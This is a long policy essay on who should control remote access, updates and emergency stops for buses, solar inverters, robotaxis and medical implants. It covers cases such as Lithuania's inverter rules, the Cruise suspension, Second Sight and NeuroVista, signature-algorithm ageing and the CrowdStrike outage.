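Singapore has gone further. Its Land Transport Authority checks the purpose of every update to a public bus before approving it, and authorised staff install it by cable at the depot, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Maintenance, Performance Optimisation and Control Deactivations of Electric Public Bus Fleets* (2026). The bus makers have assured the authority that they cannot send remote commands, and the authority plans independent technical assessments to verify this.

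Wired updates suit buses much better than pacemakers because buses return to a depot. Singapore is still studying a move to wireless updates because they deliver security patches promptly. Its 20 Yutong buses are also far easier to update by cable than the hundreds that some European operators run. Installing updates by cable does not remove a wireless link. The British letter describes how updates happen but does not establish whether the maker could still send a command.

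### Spreading the risk across makers

A city can also limit the damage by not buying too many vehicles from one source. Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses come from China and that Oslo has ordered 76 more. If every Chinese-built bus stopped at once, Ruter would lose about a fifth of its fleet. *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, without new measures, around 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation by 2033. Losing that share in a crisis would be much worse, especially because Norway relies on buses for evacuations.

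The Norwegian government is considering a cap. In August 2026 it also proposed security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the rule that new public buses must be emission-free, as Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reports. Breivik and Tjomsland object that modern diesel buses also run on software. Diesel alone is indeed no protection, but the exemption would give buyers more manufacturers to choose from.

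Denmark has been less certain that the country of origin matters. EconoTimes reports in *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* that a Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses. Movia, which runs 262 Yutong buses, still decided in September 2026 to tighten its security.

Norway also has a bus that does use AI. According to Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026), the road authority has allowed a self-driving e-ATAK from the Turkish company Karsan to run in Stavanger without a safety driver, after three years on the same route. If a Yutong bus receives a bad command, its driver can at least help the passengers off and call the depot. A bus without a driver needs someone elsewhere who can stop it, so its operator cannot block every incoming command.

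### Who can reach a solar inverter

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that homes and the grid use, and controls how much power a plant delivers. Most inverters run conventional control software, but they are usually connected to the internet, and one manufacturer may be connected to a great many of them. China had around 80% of the world's capacity to make solar and battery inverters in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026).

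Lithuania considered banning Chinese equipment from solar and wind parks but dropped the idea, partly because the equipment is cheap, pv Europe reported. Instead, it passed a law in November 2024 that bars manufacturers from countries it lists as security threats, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage plants above 100 kilowatts. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the ban covers updates, maintenance and changes of settings that a manufacturer makes without involving a third party. A local company can therefore still install the manufacturer's software.

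The rule has applied to new plants since 1 May 2025 and to existing ones since 1 May 2026, the dates given in pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024). Grid operators may now disconnect plants that do not comply, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026). There appears to be no public count of how many they have disconnected. The sanction is blunt, since it takes a plant off the grid to prevent someone else from doing so, but the loss of income gives the plant's owner a strong reason to comply.

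In 2026 the European Commission issued guidance to keep EU funds away from projects that use inverters from "high-risk" suppliers, according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers*. The listed countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but only China sells many inverters. On 8 May China's Ministry of Commerce warned that the restrictions could damage trade, supply chains and Europe's energy transition.

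Italy's energy regulator, meanwhile, requires plants above 100 kilowatts on the medium-voltage network to install a central controller that communicates with the grid operator and allows remote control of the plant's output, according to Grengy Solar's *Italian Solar Sector Gears Up For Cybersecurity Regulations On PV Systems* (2026). The deadlines in the table come from pv magazine's *Italian solar sector gears up for cybersecurity regulations on PV systems* (2026).

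| | Lithuania | EU funding guidance | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on remote control | takes it from makers in listed countries | favours other makers, whose access stays as it is | gives it to the grid operator |
| Plants | solar, wind and storage above 100 kW | projects that use EU money | solar and wind above 100 kW on medium voltage |
| Timing | new plants May 2025, existing plants May 2026 | immediate, except for projects notified by 1 May and submitted before 1 November 2026; some projects outside the EU have until April 2027 | 1 MW and above by end of 2026; 500 kW to 1 MW by end of 2027; smaller plants by March 2028 |

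Buying inverters from non-Chinese suppliers adds just under 2% to the total cost of a large solar project. The IEA put the average premium for these projects at about €12 per kilowatt, or 75% above Chinese prices, while the whole project costs around €675 per kilowatt. On smaller systems, the premium adds 3–4% for the common "string" inverters and about 20% for hybrid and micro inverters.

These are averages that don't include delays. Europe could make about 95 gigawatts of inverters in 2025, against demand of around 90, but its factories do not necessarily make the models buyers want. S&P Global found that buyers were only beginning to look for alternatives.

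The EU's approach is easier to enforce because an auditor can more easily check who made an inverter than prove that it has no hidden connection. But it leaves European manufacturers' access untouched, and a faulty update from a trusted company can switch off just as many plants. Lithuania's rule deals with the access itself, and would be stronger if it limited manufacturers of every nationality to the access their tasks require.

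Both approaches leave out most small systems. If 100,000 homes each had a 5-kilowatt inverter from the same maker, one command could remove 500 megawatts from the grid, as much as a large power station produces, without affecting any plant above Lithuania's threshold. The IEA expects the EU restrictions to miss most rooftop systems.

Attackers can also reach power equipment without going through its manufacturer. A Dutch team found almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to attack over the internet (Casey, 2026). In December 2025 attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar farms. CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, reported that the farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating. Nobody attributed that attack to an inverter manufacturer.

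### Equipment that stopped after a commercial dispute

The best-known cases of makers apparently disabling equipment arose from business disputes, although the debate about buses and inverters mostly concerns war and sabotage. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that someone had disabled them from China, though it could not establish how many. The episode led to a dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American company that sells inverters under its own brand. Deye said the affected units were in markets where it had not authorised their sale. Customers lost the use of inverters they had paid for because of a disagreement over sales territories.

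In Poland, trains made by Newag would not start after an independent workshop had serviced them. The workshop hired three security researchers, who announced in December 2023 that they had found code in the trains' software that would immobilise a train under certain conditions, such as having stood at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied adding the code, suggested that others had tampered with the software, and sued the researchers and the workshop.

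If the researchers are right, the trains needed no command from outside, so a firewall like Ruter's would not have helped. The operator found the cause only because independent specialists could examine the software. Neither the inverters nor the trains involved AI, which would make such an investigation harder. Researchers can find a list of locations in a conventional program, but a learned model might respond to a location even if no readable line mentions it. An operator that buys an AI system therefore needs the right to test it independently as well as read its code. It also needs a contract that forbids the maker from disabling the equipment over a payment or servicing dispute.

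### Stopping a fleet through its licence

A regulator can also stop a fleet without a Key by suspending the company's operating permit. The clearest example involves Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, whose cars used AI to drive.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, but its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars but still allowed tests with a safety driver. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the United States, including in states where the DMV has no authority.

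The DMV's order worked without the agency stopping any cars itself, because Cruise could withdraw the whole fleet and had a great deal to lose by refusing. A company close to bankruptcy, or one whose systems an attacker had taken over, might not comply.

The order also came 22 days after the crash, partly because the regulator depended on the company for evidence. The DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information and said it had not at first seen footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to do so but had not pointed out the dragging, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video. In 2024 Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. A regulator that can suspend a permit within hours needs to receive recordings of a serious crash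 just as quickly, without waiting for a meeting in which the company chooses what to show.

The power to suspend also covers less drastic steps. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Three years later, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways but left its city service running. A regulator can more easily impose such limits early, because passengers keep most of the service if the suspected danger turns out not to exist. The limits also make the regulator less dependent on a company's own restrictions, such as those Waymo placed on its freeway driving earlier in 2026.

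The maximum penalty is less useful for public transport. If a regulator suspended an operator that carried most of a city's passengers, many people could not get to work, so the regulator would hesitate. Spreading routes among several operators makes the threat of suspension more credible, for the same reason that buying from several makers protects a bus fleet.

### Clearing an emergency scene

Suspending a licence takes far too long to help a fire crew that finds a driverless car blocking a street. By 2023 San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of cases in which driverless cars got in its way, and that year its chief opposed letting the companies expand.

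California's 2026 rules require a much faster response, giving a company two minutes to clear its cars out of an area that officials have closed. To move a single car, a firefighter calls the company, whose staff may be able to direct it out of the way remotely. If they cannot, the firefighter uses the manual override to drive the car away. Some robotaxis, including those of Amazon's subsidiary Zoox, have no steering wheel, so crews need another way to move them, such as a low-speed control on the outside of the car.

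Remote help can also fail when a whole city needs it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff. So many cars did this at once that the answers came late and cars blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service. An earthquake or a large fire could cause the same overload while cutting the mobile connection, so an order to leave the area would not reach the cars. A regulator should therefore test the two-minute rule with the network partly down, and require cars that lose contact to leave the traffic lane where they safely can.

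Like the magnet that suspends a defibrillator's shocks, the manual override needs no central system. A thief might also learn to use it, but would gain control of only one car, whose cameras would be recording. That risk is reasonable because the override still works when the telephone line is down.

Emergency crews also need information about the incident they are responding to. Britain's new permit scheme for self-driving passenger services expands what companies share with them beyond safety information, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport* (2026). When a car is on fire, for instance, it would help crews to know immediately whether anyone is inside.

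### Should the authorities have a remote stop of their own?

Under the California rules, the company always carries out a remote order. Some police forces have wanted to stop vehicles remotely themselves. In 2014 the civil liberties group Statewatch published a work programme in which ENLETS, a network of European police technology services, proposed building a remote stopping device into every car sold in the EU. No EU law has required one.

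There is a real case for a device that can stop vehicles from a distance. It would work even if a company refused to stop its vehicles, as Waymo refused the Austin school district's request to keep its cars off the road during school travel times, or if an attacker had taken over the company's control room. It might also end a police chase without a crash. The case is a little stronger for AI vehicles, which may have no driver to obey a police officer's signal.

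But people have already misused remote stops that had a legitimate purpose. In 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, disabled more than 100 customers' cars through a system that the dealership used against people who missed payments. In August 2023, unauthorised people sent emergency stop signals over Poland's railway radio system and stopped about 20 trains. Nobody was hurt, because a train can usually stop safely on the track. Cars that stopped at once in tunnels, on level crossings and in front of ambulances would cause far more harm. Neither the dealership's system nor the railway's used AI, but a stolen police credential would work on an AI car in the same way.

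A universal Key would also be hard to protect, because thousands of officers would need access for it to be useful in a chase, and every make of car would have to accept it. A government could use it against protesters as easily as against car thieves. When a company complies, the Key would save at most the two minutes that California allows for compliance.

General Motors has a more limited system. Since its 2009 models, its OnStar service has been able to slow a stolen car at the request of the police. Officers first confirm that they can see the car and that conditions are safe. OnStar then reduces the engine's power while the driver keeps control of the steering and brakes. Owners can opt out. An attacker with a police officer's password would still have to persuade OnStar to act, and each command would only slow one car gradually.

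That is a better model for driverless fleets than a police Key. The authorities should be able to order a stop, with a short deadline and the loss of a permit for ignoring it, while the company's staff carry it out and both sides keep a record. The command should normally tell cars to finish their trips or pull over safely, and to accept no new passengers. In the Cruise crash, pulling over injured the pedestrian further, so a car that may have hit someone should stay where it is until a person has checked. If an attacker has taken over the company, a mobile network could cut off the fleet's connection, provided that the cars stop somewhere safe when they lose contact.

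Official remote control is easier to justify for a solar plant than for a vehicle. Reducing a plant's output does not strand anyone in traffic, and the grid operator has to balance supply and demand anyway. But Italy's controllers will let each grid operator send commands to many plants at once, and suddenly losing all their output could cause the blackout that the controllers are meant to help prevent. Each plant could limit how fast its output falls after a remote command, and grid operators could require a second person to approve any order that affects more generation than the reserves can replace.

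## Keeping control when the manufacturer stops support

Oslo's transport authority and the Lithuanian government worried that manufacturers could reach their equipment at any time, but owners and patients can also be left without a manufacturer's support. A heart or brain implant can stay in the body for a decade or more, and the average car on US roads is more than 12 years old. In that time a company can go bankrupt, drop a product or lose a service that the product needs. When AT&T shut down its 3G network in February 2022, some older cars could no longer call for help automatically after a crash, although their makers were still in business.

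A device that accepts only signed updates depends on whoever holds the signing credential. If the manufacturer closes without passing on the credential, nobody can fix faults in the device's software.

### Second Sight's retinal implants

The US company Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II, an implant that let some blind people see patches of light and dark. It ran conventional software, not AI, and could fail without warning. According to Science Friday, Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway at rush hour, and she lost the vision it gave her.

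More than 350 people had Second Sight's implant when the company began phasing it out in 2019, according to Fierce Biotech. Ross Doerr received his that year, and in early 2020 he learned that he was eligible for software upgrades. After hearing rumours about the company, he rang his vision therapist, who told him that the staff had just lost their jobs and that he would not get the upgrades (Strickland and Harris, 2022, *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported*). Doerr said that Second Sight contacted none of its patients after its financial difficulties in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning. By February 2022 upgrades and repairs had ended, and the company was planning to merge with a maker of drug-delivery implants.

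After Second Sight withdrew support, patients whose Argus II implants still worked could keep using them until something broke. But the company had written the software, supplied the parts and employed the therapists, so its withdrawal left no way to correct a fault. Surgeons could remove a faulty implant but not repair it.

### NeuroVista's brain implant

The Seattle company NeuroVista made an implant that warned people with epilepsy of a coming seizure. It is a closer parallel to an AI implant because computers used each patient's brain recordings to build a prediction algorithm for that patient. The implant gave no treatment, so the patient decided how to respond to a warning.

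*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (Kenneally, 2021) reports that surgeons in Melbourne implanted a seizure-predicting device in the brains of 15 people for its first human trial. Ten completed the trial, and the predictions worked remarkably well for three of them. One of the three, Rita Leggett, took medication whenever the warning light came on and stopped having seizures. She said that she and the device "became one."

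NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013 after spending $70 million, and Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. The company could no longer help if a lead broke or the site became infected, and the battery was designed to last only three years, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Leggett tried to buy the device (jmason.ie, *A brain implant changed her life*, 2024), but owning it would not have given her a new battery or an engineer who understood her algorithm. She had the legal right to refuse surgery, but she had depended on NeuroVista for everything that would have made refusing a good choice.

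Another participant, Hannah Galvin, loathed the same device. It correctly flagged as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day that she had not known about, and she became depressed. She was very relieved when surgeons removed it. So a rule requiring everyone to keep a trial implant would be as bad as one requiring everyone to give it up.

Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 and left more than 700 people without support. *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes how the neurologist Michael Okun's group searched 734 articles and found only seven relevant to abandoned neurological devices. The group then worked with people from across the field to define abandonment. The definition includes failing to meet reasonable responsibilities for medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled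 lifetime. Under that part of the definition, a company could avoid responsibility for abandonment by giving its device a short labelled lifetime.

### What a remedy needs

Several arrangements could keep a device under someone's control after its manufacturer stops supporting it. Each one needs people with the skill to use it, money to pay them, and legal permission.

| Remedy | Who has the skill | Who could pay | Legal permission |
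|---|---|---|---|
| Source code held by an independent party | engineers who work on similar devices | hospital groups, insurers or governments | release terms in the contract, and often a regulator's approval of new software |
| Notice and transfer of risk | hospitals and fleet operators; rarely patients | the manufacturer, if it plans ahead | little needed, since no software changes |
| Fund for care after a trial | the trial's own clinicians and engineers | the trial's sponsor, before it starts | rights to make parts and service the device |
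| Right to repair | garages and hospital technicians; very few people for implants | the owner | copyright exemptions, within safety rules |
| Handover to a successor or hospital | another company in the field; hospitals for settings only | a buyer that expects a return, or public money | transfer of rights and of the signing credential |

### Source code in escrow

Source code escrow means depositing a copy of the code and related technical material with an independent third party. The FDA's February 2026 guidance recommends that manufacturers keep control of a device's source code throughout the device's life, for example through escrow or backups. It also suggests that manufacturers arrange to acquire a supplier's code if the supplier ends support early.

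The FDA's advice on code escrow mainly protects manufacturers from losing code, including their suppliers' code. It does not ask for an escrow agent to release the code to anyone else if the manufacturer fails. A hospital that wants this has to put it in the purchase contract, with clear triggers such as insolvency or a missed deadline for a critical patch. Patients rarely sign such contracts, so a hospital or insurer would have to negotiate for them.

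Besides the code, engineers need the tools that turned it into working firmware and the tests that show whether a change is safe. The FDA recommends preserving all of these, along with licences for other companies' components, so that the manufacturer can keep issuing patches. For an AI device, engineers would also need the trained model and the data to retrain and test it. In NeuroVista's case, that would have meant each patient's brain recordings, which an escrow agent should not release to every buyer who asks.

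Without the signing credential, engineers could write a perfect correction and the device would refuse it. Depositing the credential in escrow as well would create another place from which someone could steal it. Existing cryptographic methods can reduce this danger by splitting the credential so that, for example, any three of five holders must cooperate to sign. The holders could be the manufacturer, the escrow agent, a hospital association, a patients' organisation and a regulator. This protects against a single theft or bankruptcy, but the five organisations would have to practise using it for years before anyone needed it.

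### Notice and the transfer of risk

The FDA advises manufacturers to tell users when they expect support to end, if they know. For devices that stay in service after that date, it recommends that manufacturers set up a process for transferring the risk to users and explain it beforehand. Manufacturers should tell users that cybersecurity risks can be expected to grow. They should also consider whether the user is able to manage those risks, particularly if the user is a patient.

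A hospital can often manage the risk of a device that its manufacturer no longer supports. It can disconnect an unsupported infusion pump from its network, watch it more closely and budget for a replacement. A bus company can do much the same, but a patient cannot put a firewall around a pacemaker, and replacing it means surgery. Telling that patient that the risk is now theirs makes them responsible for it without giving them any new control.

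A useful end-of-support notice would tell the patient and clinic which functions depend on the company's servers, whether the clinic's programming device will keep working, and whether the clinic can switch off the implant's radio. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers specify how well each part of a system works when it loses contact with the rest, even for a long time. Hospitals should ask for this information before they buy, because a clinician whose programming device needs permission from a server that has been shut down can no longer adjust or stop the implant.

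The date for ending support should depend on when the last device is sold. If a company sells a pacemaker with a ten-year battery until 2027, support should last until at least 2037, when the last patients would need a replacement anyway. Doerr received his Second Sight implant in the year the phase-out began. Under this rule, the company would have had to stop offering implants earlier or promise him years of support.

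Notice that support is ending works when a company closes a product line in an orderly way. A company that runs out of cash may have nobody left to send the notices, and the US duty to keep issuing patches is hard to enforce against a company with no staff.

### Money set aside before a trial

Trial participants are especially exposed because no hospital sells or services the device. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* that US insurers may refuse to pay for its maintenance on the grounds that it is still experimental. Hansson's *The ethics of explantation* (2021) describes a trial of brain stimulation for depression in which participants who had improved could keep the implant only if they or a charitable donor paid. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil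 and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which participants were willing to take out second mortgages.

*Consent in flux* cites a study of 44 researchers and participants that found no clear standard for whether patients should keep or give up investigational implants when a trial ends. The bioethicist Joseph Fins proposes a principle of non-abandonment, under which investigators and sponsors must provide and pay for ongoing care for everyone they implant. The US public appears to lean the same way. In preliminary results from a nationally representative survey, 77% disagreed that participants alone should be responsible for maintaining a beneficial device.

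One developer interviewed for *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called the matter a grey area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit and the participants still agree. That is a good answer to someone whose implant never worked, but a weaker one to Leggett, who did benefit and then lost that benefit. Accepting that a treatment may not work is different from accepting that a working treatment will end because investors lost interest.

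The cost is a more serious objection. Suppose a small team to maintain software and make spare parts costs $2 million a year. That is about $5,700 a year for each of Second Sight's 350 patients, but about $133,000 for each of NeuroVista's 15. A fund could realistically have paid for Leggett's surgery, follow-up and counselling, which she did not get after the trial, but perhaps not for a production line serving so few people. Insurance that covers many trials would spread the cost better than a separate reserve for each, and standard batteries and connectors would reduce it.

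van Stuijvenberg, Bassil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, set out what ethics committees should check. Their advice includes the following:

- a trial should not start without enough money for participants to have the implant removed or to refuse removal and keep it;
- nobody may force a participant to have the device taken out, and removal should need fresh consent;
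- plans should cover spare parts, repair knowledge and software as well as medical care;
- the insurance or guarantee that EU law requires for harm to trial participants should explicitly cover the manufacturer's bankruptcy.

They also accept that a study may exclude, from the start, people who say they would refuse removal, which could weaken protection for the people who care most about keeping the device. The team based its advice on European law and did not seek a formal consensus, but its list is still the most practical one available, and committees can act on it now. In a Dutch study, *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, one committee had already asked that patients have access after a brain-computer interface trial, according to their wishes and at no cost to them.

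A committee should also check who controls the fund. If it stays in the company's accounts, creditors may take it in a bankruptcy, so a hospital or an independent trust should hold it. One named organisation should be in charge of spending it. People interviewed for *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* expected companies, universities and doctors to coordinate their care, but the study warns that sharing responsibility can leave no one responsible.

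### A right to repair

The patients who wrote their own insulin software showed that users can sometimes maintain a medical device without its manufacturer. One of Autonomic Technologies' former patients, an electrical engineer in Germany, kept his stimulator working by repairing the equipment outside his body. But most patients are not engineers, and replacing an implanted battery requires surgery.

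US copyright rules have allowed people to bypass software locks to repair medical devices since 2021, and a similar exemption covers cars. The exemptions do not let anyone sell tools for bypassing the locks, so they do not help owners who lack the skill to make their own. Under safety law, a company that significantly changes a device's performance, for example by writing new firmware for an implant, may count as its manufacturer and need the FDA's authorisation. The EU's repair directive, which took effect in July 2026, covers products such as washing machines and phones but not implants or cars.

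A right to repair can also weaken security, because attackers can exploit the access it gives repairers. Massachusetts voters approved a law in 2020 that gives owners and independent garages access to the data that cars send wirelessly. In 2023 NHTSA told carmakers not to comply, because a stranger might use open remote access to control steering or brakes. Two months later it accepted a compromise that lets garages connect from beside the car by short-range wireless. The same compromise suits implants. After support ends, independent clinics could get the codes and manuals for close-range access, while remote access stays blocked.

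### A successor or a hospital

Some recent failures ended better because another company bought the technology. Pixium Vision, a French company, became insolvent during a trial of its retinal implant. Science Corporation bought the technology in 2024 and the trial continued. In October 2025, researchers reported that 26 of the 32 people who reached the one-year check had meaningfully better sight. When the truck maker Nikola went bankrupt in 2025, Hyroad Energy bought 113 of its hydrogen trucks along with spare parts and software, and planned to support other owners.

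Buying a bankrupt manufacturer's vehicles may not secure the software services they depend on. Fisker, an electric-car maker, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, and the leasing company American Lease agreed to buy about 3,300 of its cars. American Lease later learned that Fisker could not move the cars' data to a server that the buyer controlled. The two sides eventually agreed on continued access to the software services. Fisker's cars had drivers, but a self-driving car would be in a worse position because it needs fresh maps, corrections and remote staff to run at all. Robotaxi companies avoid this problem for customers by owning their fleets, so when General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024, no passenger was left with an unsupported car.

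A successor also acquires the signing credential, which gives it access to devices in other people's bodies or vehicles. A bankruptcy court normally looks for the best price, and the highest bidder might have poor security or no interest in existing users. Regulators should therefore have to approve any buyer before it receives the credential, and the sale should require the buyer to support devices already in use.

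If nobody wants to buy, a hospital can take over some of the powers. It already has the patient's trust and the clinical skill to adjust or stop the device, but it should not have the power to issue updates unless it hires firmware engineers. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks the more radical question of whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights over devices that have become part of someone's body. Giving those rights to patients would settle the question of permission, but they would still need to find and pay an engineer.

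### When the cryptography ages

A device can also lose its protection while its manufacturer is still in business. Signed updates are safe only while nobody can work out the private key from the public key. If a mathematical advance makes that possible, an attacker could sign software without stealing the private key.

The FDA recommends standard cryptography that experts expect to stay strong throughout the device's service life, and advises against algorithms that standards bodies have already deprecated. It is hard to predict which algorithms will last that long. A 2024 draft timetable from the US standards agency NIST would end the use of today's most common signature algorithms by 2035, mainly because of the threat from quantum computers. A pacemaker implanted in 2026 with a ten-year battery would still be running in 2036.

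AI has added to the uncertainty. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027. They named no algorithms, so a manufacturer cannot tell from the announcement whether its implants or cars are exposed. Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which some devices use for signatures.

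Manufacturers can replace an ageing signature algorithm, but the order of events matters:

1. The manufacturer writes firmware that contains the new checking method and a new public key.
2. It signs this firmware with the old algorithm, because the device cannot check any other.
3. The device installs it and from then on accepts only the new kind of signature.

All of this has to happen before anyone can forge the old signature, because after that the device could not tell the real replacement from a fake one. Only the holder of the signing credential can start the process, so a device whose manufacturer has closed may keep its old algorithm permanently.

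Even with a willing manufacturer, implants would move to post-quantum signatures slowly, as they did to Abbott's updated firmware. Some devices also keep the code that checks signatures in memory that nobody can rewrite. The FDA's advice to leave spare storage and processing capacity for future updates helps, since post-quantum signatures are larger. One common type takes about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a widely used older type. The difference is trivial for an occasional firmware update, but it matters more for an implant that has to check signatures every time it communicates, because each check uses power from a battery that only surgery can replace.

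Manufacturers should first find out which signature algorithm each model uses and whether an update can change it. Cars and power equipment that can be updated remotely are the most urgent, because an attacker with a forged signature could reach many at once, and they are also the easiest to fix. Implants that accept firmware only through a clinic's wand are less urgent.

Before ending support, a company can use its final update to decide what software its devices will accept. The update could install the newest signature method and pass the signing credential to a successor. If there is no successor, it could block all further updates, which keeps out forged ones but makes every remaining fault permanent. Owners of cars or solar inverters could instead be allowed to unlock them with a physical switch and install third-party software, subject to safety rules. For an implant, blocking all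 updates is the safer default, provided the clinic can still adjust the treatment, return the implant to a tested fixed mode and switch it off.

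## Choosing a complete arrangement and testing it

Second Sight's patients depended on one company for everything, and giving every power to another single party would create the same weakness. A designer or regulator therefore has to compare whole key-holding arrangements, and accept that improving an arrangement on one of the six tests often weakens it on another.

### Five arrangements against six tests

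The manufacturer writes the software in every column of the table, but the columns differ in who decides when new software runs, and who can overrule, stop or refuse. Under divided control, the manufacturer signs an update, the clinic or operator releases it, and the user may refuse within limits. The regulator can compel a company to act but has no key to command the device. The entries are judgements based on the cases in earlier sections, since nobody has tried all five arrangements on the same product.

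| Test | Maker alone | User alone | Clinic or operator alone | Regulator with a Key | Divided control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of correction | days, once a fix exists | varies from person to person | weeks to months | quick to stop devices, no quicker to repair them | days for a fleet, months for implants |
| Share of devices reached | nearly all that are online | low if people never hear of the fix | high in a depot, uneven across clinics | nearly all that are online | high for a fleet; for implants, depends on clinics offering it |
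| Harm if one holder errs or is compromised | every device of a type | one device | one clinic's patients or one fleet | every make at once | small if the release is staged |
| Consent | weak | strongest | good if staff ask | weak | strong for implants, limited on the road |
| Access in an emergency | poor if staff must telephone the maker | fails if the user is unconscious | good at the home clinic, poor elsewhere | depends on an official being available | good if a physical stop needs no credential |
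| Continuity | ends with the maker | device runs on without repairs | adjusting and stopping continue, repairs end | stopping continues, repairs end | repairs continue if a successor gets the signing credential |

Leaving everything to the maker is the fastest option, and Waymo corrected a whole fleet in 13 days that way, but one bad release can reach every device. Leaving everything to users keeps both mistakes and corrections on one device. A clinic or operator knows its own patients or vehicles, but it cannot see the pattern when a fault shows up once in each of fifty clinics.

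A regulator with its own Key would have to investigate accidents that its commands might have caused, and it could not do that impartially. Giving the regulator a Key still looks attractive after a company has turned down a reasonable request, as Waymo did in Austin.

Divided control is slower than control by the maker alone and gives the user less freedom than control by the user alone. Its advantage is that none of its entries in the comparison is disastrous, provided that the parties really are separate and someone releases updates in stages. This is worth the extra effort for a device that can kill its user or stop a city's transport, but not for a low-risk device such as a thermometer.

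### How divided control works

Accountants use a principle called separation of duties, in which one clerk enters a payment and another approves it, so neither can steal the money alone. Likewise, no single party should be able to both sign and release software for an AI device.

Under two-party approval, the device installs an update only if it carries both the maker's signature and the operator's release. Suppose each party has a 1% chance per year of having its credential stolen. If the thefts are independent, the chance that both credentials are stolen in the same year is 1 in 10,000. But if a tenth of each party's risk comes from something they share, such as a common login service, that shared cause alone creates a 0.1% chance of losing both, and the total rises to roughly 1 in 900. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the two parties not using the same suppliers.

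Two approvals also do little to prevent honest mistakes if the second party approves everything it receives. The operator has to test the software on its own equipment before approving it.

A gateway is a computer that the operator runs between its vehicles or machines and the outside world. It holds each update until the operator releases it and records what passes through, much as Ruter's firewall and delay do for its buses. Each vehicle or machine should still check the maker's signature itself, because an intruder may get into the gateway. The FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker already controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages.

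Isolating a device's networked parts from the parts that deliver care also helps. Woods and colleagues describe a 2017 press event at which the German company Dräger taught journalists to break into ventilators running a basic installation of Windows XP, an outdated operating system. The same techniques failed against Dräger's own version, which had this isolation. Professional testers could not break in over the network either.

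Staged release means sending an update to a few devices, waiting, then sending it to progressively larger groups. If a fault has probability *p* of appearing on a given device on a given day, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* device-days is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten buses running for a week give 70 device-days. If the fault occurs once in 200 device-days, the operator has a 30% chance of seeing it in that week. A 95% chance requires about 600 device-days, or 100 buses for six days or ten buses for two months.

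The formula assumes that the test period resembles ordinary service. A July trial of Waymo's cars, however large, would not have shown how they behaved around school buses, because most schools are closed then.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent failure of staging involved CrowdStrike's software for detecting attacks on computers, rather than implants or vehicles. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent a small configuration file to customers' Windows machines, and the machines began to crash. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. It took ten days to bring about 99% of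 the company's Windows installations back online.

The failure came from a file of fixed rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, not from the AI models that the product also contains. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the new type of rule had 21 inputs, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. Every earlier test had accepted any value for the last input, so the software never had to read it. Four rules of the same type had already run without trouble. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value for the last input, so the software tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

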